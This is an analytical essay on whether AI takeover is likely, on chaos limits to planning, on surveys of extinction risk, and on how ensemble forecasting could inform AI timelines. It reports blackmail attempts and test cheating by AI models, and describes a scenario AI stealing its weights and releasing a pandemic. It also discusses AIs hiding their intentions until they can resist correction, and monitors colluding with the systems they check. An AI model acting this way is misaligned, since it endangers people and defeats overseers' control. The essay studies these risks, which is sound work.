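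The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of existing models. The book's supplement presents cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at programming as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and thoroughly human. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the much more common good behaviour, because developers train models until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this wrongly treats good behaviour as a possible cover for harmful intent.

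Friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could seize control, because nobody has seen an AI in that position. Discounting this evidence leaves the third premise uncertain, but doesn't establish that the AI has hostile goals. Human-like drives would not be entirely reassuring either, since many humans have seized power.

### Would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. An AI could think much faster than people, copy itself within minutes and invent weapons nobody had foreseen. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) answers that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI named Sable steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security could have stopped Sable at several of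 these points, and other AI systems could have watched it for signs of malice.

According to Kraus, the authors reply that people would not know how to keep those other systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another instead. This makes the fourth premise depend on the third, because developers who can give AI systems the goals they intend can also build reliable monitors. Without that ability, the monitors may cooperate with the systems they are supposed to check.

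Another dispute is over whether people will get a warning before AI can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct faults. The book's supplement replies with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, however quickly they grew.

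Gradual progress helps prevent an AI takeover if dangerous goals become apparent while people can still correct them. It helps much less if an AI has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Researchers can look for evidence of this by testing whether models already behave differently when given cues that nobody is watching.

### Will anyone build it?

The first premise is partly a forecast about technology. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, that no law of physics forbids it, and that AI can speed up the research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. This is less advanced than superintelligence, and the survey counted it as existing if most of the panel would agree that it did.

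The first premise is also a forecast about politics, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope to make it false through an international treaty to stop this research. They doubt that frightening events would lead governments to act, because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks they underrate public alarm. He notes that in their scenario Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet there is still no meaningful regulation of AI and the company that owns Sable does no real safety testing.

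That combination did not occur, because the US government intervened against Anthropic's most advanced models five months before Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The intervention supports Kraus's view that the world will react as AI advances. It is much weaker evidence that governments would stop a superintelligence, since Anthropic had its models back in service after 19 days.

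### What chaos rules out

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. Reliable planning requires prediction, and chaos magnifies small measurement errors that more thinking can't remove.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a pinball table with three round disks at the top, where the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them. Suppose two shots travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit a disk of radius R. The directions the surface faces at the two points of impact differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. When the shots reach the next disk, a distance L away, they are at least 2L/R × d apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least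 five.

An error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if two shots began an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better. Greater precision also adds few predictable bounces. A player who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and one who aims a million times more precisely can predict just under 12.

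AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses takeover stories in which an AI changes one person's tone of voice and foresees the whole chain of events leading to its victory. It also casts doubt on whether an AI could manipulate people by rehearsing on simulated copies of their brains, because networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Where they do, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second.

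But an agent can often control what it can't predict. Suppose a player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it to within 1 mm of the intended path. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, the ball would be up to 5 mm off at the next one, and the player would correct it again. The player could repeat this indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. A player accurate to 0.1 mm would need to correct the ball only every third bounce, when the error had reached up to 12.5 mm.

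The rules of pinball forbid such nudges, but Heninger observes that professionals mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it there. This undermines his conclusion that chaos severely limits how skilled a player can be. His calculation gives a limit on how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path between the disks, not on how many points the player can score.

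Chaos still makes a takeover implausible if it relies on a long, precise plan that is never corrected. An AI that adjusted its plan as it went would avoid this limit, but it would need up-to-date information and the means to act on it. If it were hiding its intentions, each correction would also give people another chance to notice them. People can correct course too, so the outcome would depend on how much better the AI was at this than its opponents, which the pinball calculation does not measure. AI Impacts itself thinks it unlikely that people aided by narrower AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

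### Several possible end states

In writing about the future, "attractor state" often means an arrangement that would persist once the world reached it. A mathematical attractor must also draw in trajectories from a range of starting states. Human extinction would be permanent, but that doesn't make it likely. Someone who calls it an attractor in the mathematical sense has to show that many different histories lead to extinction.

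Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that any world that builds a superintelligence with current methods will reach the same result, whichever company builds it and whatever it does first. Many of their critics think several lasting results are possible: AI systems might take control, a dictatorship might use AI to make itself permanent, or people might keep secure control of AI for good.

If several of these arrangements could last forever, the future is intransitive, meaning that more than one long-run outcome is possible and chance may decide between them. Heninger and Johnson call this kind of chaos multistable and point out that even its statistics can't be predicted reliably. A forecaster could list every end state correctly and still not know which one will occur.

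Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of an AI takeover and a 4% chance that people secure lasting control, until one of the two happens. There is then a 95% chance that one of them happens within 50 years, and a one in three chance that takeover comes first. If the yearly chance of takeover is 4% instead, the chance that it comes first rises to one in two, and if it is 1%, it falls to one in five. The forecast that one of the two will happen hardly depends on the exact figures, but the forecast of which comes first depends on the ratio between two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

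Persistence is also hard to establish in advance. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years would look permanent to everyone living under it, but if it eventually collapsed, the system would be only almost intransitive.

### What probabilities do forecasters give?

Surveys have asked about several versions of an AI catastrophe.

| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
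| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 11 people concerned about AI, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
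| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The first row appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5%, which mainly shows how much the result depends on who attends. The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The last two rows come from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a structured debate between people chosen because they disagreed.

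Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, over 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that people mean different things by the word. None of the surveys in the table asked about takeover alone. The 2026 question would count a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI, but not a bloodless takeover.

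Forecasts depend heavily on the size of the event. The 2026 survey also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median expert gave it 62%. Low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

The superforecasters of 2022 also greatly underestimated AI's progress on tests over the following three years. That doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low, because forecasting progress on mathematics problems is different from forecasting catastrophe. But the experts surveyed in 2026 thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Anyone who shares that view and expected slow progress in 2022 should have raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe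 since then.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they look for a way to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the accidents of drivers in the same city, but AI takeover has no reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of losing control of AI, so the estimate rests on the forecaster's judgment.

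A good track record also does little to show whether a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better, and under another, about a trillion.

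*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tried to find usable comparisons, or reference classes, for estimating the risk. The probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the comparison, and the probability of AI control over the resources that people now hold ranged from 5% to 60%. The estimates therefore depend largely on the choice of reference class. They also suggest that loss of control is considerably more likely than extinction, and that most comparisons don't support a probability of doom above one half.

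The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policymakers have to assume some probability of catastrophe, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safety measure would cut that probability by a tenth and cost 0.1% of everything at stake. It is worth its cost if the probability is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, and uncertainty doesn't justify assuming 0.01% any more than it justifies assuming 10%. The experts' median of 3% is above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so the decision can depend on which estimate the government uses, even if both are unreliable.

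*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) adds that probabilities help people say what they expect. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which one reader may take to mean 2% and another 40%. But a number can also make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) makes this complaint about a statement by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%.

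Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Where such policies exist, governments don't need an exact probability. This approach is less helpful for choices such as whether to halt the development of superintelligence, which would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the risk is tiny but would be well worth it if the risk is large. Gowers avoids estimating the total risk by pointing out that lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. But applying this argument to a project requires an estimate of how much the project would lower the risk, which is no easier to justify than an estimate of the total risk.

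### Which takeover claims can be tested?

Several of the claims behind the premises are conditional, and researchers can test them on existing systems. They can train a model towards a chosen goal, put it in unfamiliar situations, and count how often it pursues something else. They can also have a stronger model attempt a forbidden task in a simulation while a weaker one monitors it, and measure how the stronger model's success rate changes as the gap in capability widens. The results support predictions of the second kind, which give the rate of failure under stated conditions. Those predictions extend to a superintelligence only if the pattern still holds once a system is capable of taking over, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail at that point.

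"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is also conditional. It could turn out to be false, contrary to what Barnett and colleagues suggest, if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people lived alongside it for a century. But the only direct test is to build one, so the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

"AI will take over by 2036" is a forecast of a single event. It depends both on whether anyone builds an AI capable of taking over by then and on what that AI would do. If no takeover happens, we will learn little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and we consider them equally likely to be right. If 2036 passes without a takeover, our confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

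## How do ensemble forecasts work, and how are they checked?

An ensemble forecast runs a model many times, varying things the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster can be fairly confident where the runs, called members, stay close together, but less so where they drift apart. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. It now runs 51 members: a control run that starts from the best estimate of the present weather, and 50 others that include small changes. They have a resolution of about nine kilometres and a range of 15 days (Lang 2024).

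Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, traces forecast uncertainty to the present state of the atmosphere, the model, and outside influences such as volcanoes and future emissions. Forecasters can vary the starting conditions, the physics within a model, or the model itself.

### Varying the starting conditions

To vary the starting conditions, ECMWF calculates which small changes would grow fastest over a set period and adds those. Palmer explains why it doesn't instead add random errors about as large as the measurement errors. A weather model had about ten million variables in 2006, and many random changes to them would not grow. The known measurement errors also understate the real uncertainty, partly because a thermometer measures one spot while the model represents a wide area. Lang reports that the ensemble would be too narrow without the fastest-growing changes.

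Kalnay (2008), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, describes a simpler method called breeding. Forecasters run a model twice from slightly different states and, at regular intervals, shrink the difference between the runs back to its original size. After several rounds, the difference has the shape of the errors that grow fastest in the current weather.

Climate scientists also vary the starting conditions, but they do it to measure how much the climate fluctuates by chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses 50 runs of one Canadian model to show the size of these fluctuations around the average of 39 models. All 50 runs share that model's faults, so their spread does not account for those faults.

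### Varying the physics

Weather models can't represent each cloud or gust, so they use simplified formulas to estimate the combined effect of such small features. ECMWF multiplies the changes these formulas produce by 1 + α, where α is a random number that varies gradually over space and time.

Forecasters can also vary the constants in the formulas. Laura Baker of the University of Reading describes an experiment that varied 16 of them at random within set ranges. This increased the ensemble's spread and improved its forecasts of wind, temperature and humidity near the ground.

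Such changes usually make each member slightly worse. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* notes that, averaged over many forecasts, every altered member has less skill than the control run. But the control run gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. All the members share the same model structure, so varying the physics in this way can't represent a process the model leaves out.

### Using different models

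A set of different models can represent some of these structural errors. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 84 climate models from at least 43 institutes in an international project that runs them through the same experiments. In many studies, the average of several models matched observations better than individual models did, because some of the models' errors cancelled out.

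Climate scientists call this collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whichever models institutes happened to have. Nobody designed it as a representative sample, so if 80% of the models project a drier summer in some region, the probability of a drier summer is not necessarily 80%.

If researchers run each model only once, they also cannot tell differences between the models from chance fluctuations, as the climate research organisation Ouranos points out in *Ensembles of climate simulations*. They need many runs of the same model to separate the two.

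None of these ensembles covers uncertainty about future emissions. Climate scientists usually run a separate set of simulations for each emissions scenario, which gives predictions of the second kind. *Sensitivity to initial conditions and external forcing in climate predictions* (Corti, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the effects of forcing and starting conditions over ten years. Researchers started models from the conditions of 1965 and 1995, and paired each start with each period's greenhouse gases and airborne particles. Starting conditions affected sea-surface temperatures for several years in some regions, including the North Atlantic.

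### From members to probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to calculate the share of members that forecast the event. Suppose ten members forecast maximum temperatures of 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23°C for a day next week. Three are above 20°C, so the forecast probability of exceeding 20°C is 30%.

Palmer shows the value of such a probability with the story of Charlie, a builder who laid 3,000 square yards of concrete after a forecast of a 5°C minimum, and lost it to frost. If postponing the work costs C and a frost after laying the concrete costs L, Charlie should go ahead only when the probability of frost is below C/L. If C is £1,000 and L is £10,000, the threshold is 10%. He should therefore wait if ten of 50 members forecast frost, even if the average of all 50 forecasts is well above freezing.

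### Correcting an ensemble with observations

Counting members treats them all as equally plausible. Once a new measurement arrives, forecasters can give more weight to the members whose forecasts were closer to it. One method gives each member a weight proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between its forecast and the measurement, and σ is the typical measurement error.

Suppose four ensemble members have forecast the temperature at noon and whether there will be frost that night. At noon, a thermometer with a typical error of 1°C reads 12°C.

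| Member's noon forecast | Frost that night? | e^(−d²/2σ²) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | Yes | 0.14 | 7% |
| 11°C | Yes | 0.61 | 32% |
| 12°C | No | 1.00 | 53% |
| 14°C | No | 0.14 | 7% |

The probability of frost falls from 50% to about 40%.

Weighting can't correct an ensemble if every member is wrong, because the weights only compare members with one another. If the thermometer had read 20°C, the last member would have received almost all the weight despite being six degrees off.

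Weather centres avoid much of this problem by correcting the starting state before each new forecast. Suppose the previous forecast put the present temperature at 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 1°C. The best estimate is the x that minimises (x − 10)²/2² + (x − 13)²/1², which is 12.4°C. Palmer gives the version of this formula that ECMWF applies to the whole atmosphere.

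Climate scientists weight whole models. In the scheme Brunner (2021) presents, a model gets less weight the further its simulations are from observations and the more it resembles other models. Two identical models split one model's weight equally. The IPCC's 2021 report gave less weight to models whose warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide fell outside the report's plausible range, as RealClimate (2021) explains.

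### Four checks

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, so forecasters check ensembles over many occasions. Kalnay writes that in a good ensemble, the truth looks like one of the members. The first three checks test this.

1. The rank histogram counts where the outcome falls among the members. Ten members leave 11 slots: one below them all, nine between neighbours and one above them all. If the maximum in the earlier example turns out to be 21.5°C, it falls in the ninth slot. In a reliable ensemble, each slot is equally likely, so 1,100 forecasts should put about 100 outcomes in each. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, describes how to read other shapes. A U shape suggests that the ensemble is too narrow, a dome that it is too wide, and a peak at one end that its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

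2. The second check compares spread with error. If the outcome behaves like another member, it varies around the centre of the forecast with the same variance as the members, S². The average of n members also misses the centre slightly, which adds S²/n. The average squared error should therefore be S² × (n + 1)/n, a relation that Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, set out for reliable ensembles in general.

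3. A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, groups forecasts by their stated probability. Rain should follow about 30% of all the forecasts that gave it a 30% chance. Small ensembles can look overconfident on this check even if their members are realistic.

4. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the quality of the whole distribution, and lower scores are better. For an ensemble, it is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members (counting every pair, including each member with itself). For the ten members above and an outcome of 21.5°C, this is 3.4 − 1.65 = 1.75. For a single forecast, the score is simply the size of the error.

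The CRPS is a proper score, which means forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. According to Leutbecher (2025), ECMWF's record of these scores goes back to 1994, when it began running its ensemble daily.

### How a narrow ensemble reveals itself

Suppose that forecasts like the one above have a spread (standard deviation) of 3°C, but outcomes vary around the centre of the forecast with a standard deviation of 6°C. The table compares this ensemble with a reliable one, assuming that members and outcomes follow bell curves with the same centre.

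| Check | Reliable ensemble (spread 6°C) | Narrow ensemble (spread 3°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes outside the range of all ten members | 18% | 46% |
| Typical error of the average that the spread implies | 6.3°C | 3.1°C |
| Actual typical error of the average | 6.3°C | 6.1°C |
| Average probability given to a temperature at least 3°C above the centre | 31% | 16% |
| How often such temperatures occur | 31% | 31% |
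| Average CRPS | 3.72 | 3.83 |

Over 1,100 forecasts with the narrow ensemble, about 253 outcomes would fall in each end slot of the rank histogram and an average of 66 in each of the other nine, forming a clear U shape.

One outcome outside the range doesn't show that an ensemble is unreliable, because even the reliable one misses 18% of the time. Over 50 independent forecasts, the reliable ensemble would miss about nine times, and rarely more than 15, while the narrow one would miss about 23 times. Forecasts for neighbouring days or towns tend to miss together, so in practice forecasters need more than 50 to tell the two apart.

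The narrow ensemble's CRPS is only about 3% worse, so the fault would be hard to detect from the score alone. But the CRPS does penalise too wide a spread. An ensemble with a spread of 12°C would contain nearly every outcome, yet its CRPS would be 4.61.

Some real ensembles have missed the outcome far more often than they should. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) compares ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of the next day's strongest winds with measurements at 228 German weather stations. The observed wind should have fallen within the members' range 96% of the time, but did so in only 43% of 83,220 cases. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components* (2013) reports a smaller shortfall for an 11-member Hungarian ensemble, whose range contained 61% of outcomes instead of 83%.

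Forecasters can correct much of this by using past errors to adjust and widen new forecasts. In *Ensemble Prediction*, Leutbecher reports that in one comparison, ECMWF's ensemble, corrected this way, did as well as a combination of the four best ensembles from different centres.

### How an unreliable ensemble can pass

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. For example, an ensemble might be too warm in some weather, too cold in other weather and too wide the rest of the time. The first two faults put too many outcomes in the end slots and the third puts too many in the middle, so these effects can cancel out. An ensemble with the right spread can also produce a misleading U shape if it is too warm half the time and too cold the other half.

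Dirkson and Buehner show that comparing spread with error has a similar weakness. From one forecast to the next, members may swing further from normal conditions than the real weather does and still have a spread that matches their average error. In that case, a centre that adjusts the spread to do better on the check can make its forecasts worse. They recommend checking separately whether the members have the right long-run average, whether they have the right long-run variance, and whether they correlate with the truth as strongly as with one another.

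### Shared errors in climate models

Institutes often adapt existing climate models instead of writing new ones, so agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models would be. Katzenberger and colleagues point out that when most models share components or assumptions, averaging their results does not remove the shared errors.

Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.2, an illustrative figure. Averaging n models then reduces the error as much as averaging n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent ones. For 39 models that is about 4.5, and it can't exceed five however many models are added. Nobody can measure the true correlation for the climate of 2100. Brunner's method gives less weight to models that produce similar results, but similar results don't prove that models share errors, because two independent teams that both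 got the physics right would also produce them.

### Can a tiny structural error ruin an ensemble?

Shared errors can leave the truth outside every member. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny error in a model's form can have this effect. They imagine a pond in which r is the number of fish as a share of the maximum. A forecaster uses the model

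next week's r = 4r(1 − r)

while the fish actually follow

next week's r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

From the same starting point, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 members from slightly different starts under each formula. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight.

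The reason is that small differences in this model double each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week, on a scale from 0 to 1, would grow to 0.64 seven weeks later if nothing slowed it. Varying the starting conditions doesn't help, because the wrong formula pushes neighbouring ensemble members off course together.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 starting distributions. At eight weeks, only a quarter of the forecasts were about right, and nearly half were as misleading as the first.

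The four-week forecasts looked good, so Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set its odds. Nine gamblers each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes whose probabilities fell within a fixed range. The gamblers knew no more than the casino did, yet after 2,500 rounds seven of them had at least ten times their original money. The researchers then simulated 2,048 casinos, each starting with £1 million. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40 rounds.

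They argue that using many models doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can list all possible models or say how much weight each deserves, and the list might not include a correct one. They suggest offering shorter odds instead. When the casino treated every outcome as having at least a 20% chance, none of the gamblers could profit from its errors. But the casino's figures no longer added up to 100%, so they were not probabilities in the usual sense.

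Frigg and colleagues think the problem is general. A model is structurally stable if small changes to its equations don't change its overall pattern of behaviour, and mathematicians have proved that some systems can't be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses a nonlinear model for quantitative forecasts to show first that the model is structurally stable.

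Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reject this demand in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. (Their opponents call the problem the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect.) The paper makes three main objections.

1. Structural instability has no implications for the size or speed of errors. A model counts as unstable if even one of its close neighbours behaves differently in kind, although the rest may give almost identical forecasts. Models of the solar system are unstable in this sense and still predict the planets' positions very well.

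2. The fish pond is not a typical case. Two formulas can differ by very little after one step and still represent quite different processes. With so weak a test of closeness, it is possible to find a "close" model that does almost anything, and there is no reason to think that real modelling errors resemble the one in the example.

3. Modellers usually find that small changes in a model's structure make little difference to its results. Where they do matter, researchers have to learn this case by case.

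Nabergall and colleagues cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as a case where the difference between models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Seven to ten days ahead, the European (ECMWF) ensemble accurately predicted landfall in New York, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argue that these criticisms fail and that structural error limits the probability forecasts of any structurally unstable model. In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) notes that both sides agree that structural error is a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many.

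Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger argument about how general the problem is, because the mathematics doesn't show that most small errors ruin a forecast. But the fish pond example does show that all the members of an ensemble can agree and be wrong, and that nothing within the ensemble reveals it. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes would reveal it quickly. Nearly half of the eight-week forecasts barely overlapped with the truth, so a few dozen of them would produce a clear U-shaped rank histogram.

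The pond also shows the difference between forecasting a state and forecasting statistics. After 16 to 32 weeks, the two sets of members looked alike again, because both had spread out over the model's long-run range. A forecaster with the wrong formula could therefore have described the pond's long-run statistics fairly well. Frigg and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other systems, and that a climate under changing conditions has no fixed long-run statistics.

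### What stands in for scoring climate projections?

A weather centre can check a forecast within days, but a climate projection for 2100 can be checked against only one outcome, which will come too late to improve the model. Katzenberger and colleagues explain that modellers usually compare simulations of past climate with observations instead. Some comparisons test whether a model reproduces the observed averages, variability and geographical patterns. Others test whether it gets the underlying processes right, because a model can match past temperatures through errors that cancel out.

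These tests assume that a model that simulates the past badly will also simulate the future badly. A model that simulates the past well can still get the future wrong, because a process that hardly mattered in the past may become important in a warmer world. A good match with past observations is also weaker evidence if the developers adjusted the model to fit them. Evidence about climates from long before modern measurements can help, since it covers a wider range of conditions.

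Researchers can also run hindcasts, which are forecasts that start from the known state of a past year and use no later weather observations. Corti reports that hindcasts several years long gave reliable probabilities for the North Atlantic, even after researchers removed the long-term warming trend. Far fewer of these tests are possible than tests of weather forecasts, because 50 years of records contain only ten separate five-year periods. Over ten forecasts, the outcome would fall outside the range of a reliable ten-member ensemble about twice. If the ensemble had half the proper spread, this would happen four or five times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing many regions helps, but less than the same number of independent tests would, because the regions' climates vary together.

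The final range for a century-long projection therefore depends partly on expert judgment. *Escape from model land*, by Thompson and Smith, argues that decisions should rest on the best estimate of what will happen in the real world, which may differ from an imperfect model's results. The IPCC made such an estimate in 2021 when it judged how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide could plausibly cause, and gave less weight to the models outside that range.

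## What would ensembles add to AI forecasting?

AI forecasters already use several methods that work like ensembles. The table sets each one beside its nearest equivalent in weather or climate forecasting.

| Practice | What differs between members | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs of one timeline model | Parameters | One weather model with varied physics |
| Several timeline models side by side | The form of the model | A set of different climate models |
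| Pooled human forecasts | People, and whatever models they have in mind | Different models that nobody has written down |
| Teams of forecasting bots | Language models, prompts and research | Different models that share much of their data |
| Repeated strategy games | Players' decisions and chance events | One model started many times from varied conditions |

Training one network with many random seeds is closer still to a weather ensemble, but it is practical only for small networks. The methods in the table can address questions about whole companies and countries but, apart from the bots, have had little testing against outcomes. The AI Futures Project's simulation did badly in an early test in November 2026.

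### The November 2026 miss

Each run of the AI Futures Model traces one possible course of AI progress, including how much AI speeds up that progress. Forecasters can compare this speed-up with evidence long before anyone knows when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. Pooling their forecasts would not have helped, because the average would also have been below 4%.

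Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly in August because the model's three methods for estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave similar results. But Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters for all three methods, and each fed its estimate into the same simulation, so their agreement was weak evidence about whether the rest of the simulation was right.

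Lifland and Halstead allowed for unknown errors, but mainly by moving their dates for an Automated Coder later. For example, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of one by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%. The surprise in November pointed towards earlier dates.

The ranges that go into such an ensemble are judgments, and they can change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

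### What one miss shows about spread

A reliable ensemble should miss by this much about once in 25 forecasts, but a single miss is still evidence that the ensemble is too narrow. Suppose its members follow a bell curve, but outcomes vary twice as widely as the members do. Then 19% of outcomes would exceed a value that only 4% of members exceed. Someone who thought before the miss that the ensemble was equally likely to be reliable or half as wide as it should be should now be 83% confident that it is too narrow.

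But an ensemble can also miss because its centre is wrong. If the spread were right and the centre one standard deviation too low, such values would occur 23% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of whether the ensemble is too narrow or too slow. Widening the range would correct the first problem, while the second calls for earlier dates. More forecasts would help to tell them apart, because a slow ensemble keeps missing on the same side.

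The August ensemble may not have missed. Nobody can measure AI's contribution to AI progress directly, as a weather forecaster can measure temperature. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. If the overall acceleration were 1.5, the bottom of METR's 95% interval, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the gain would imply a speed-up from AI of 1.4 instead of 1.7. If the overall acceleration were 2.8, the top of the interval, the speed-up from AI would be 2.4.

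AI's share could also be much smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR rejected faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli cites a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth rate of experimental compute speeds up progress 1.24-fold, even if AI helps no more than before.

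Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This estimate is low because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

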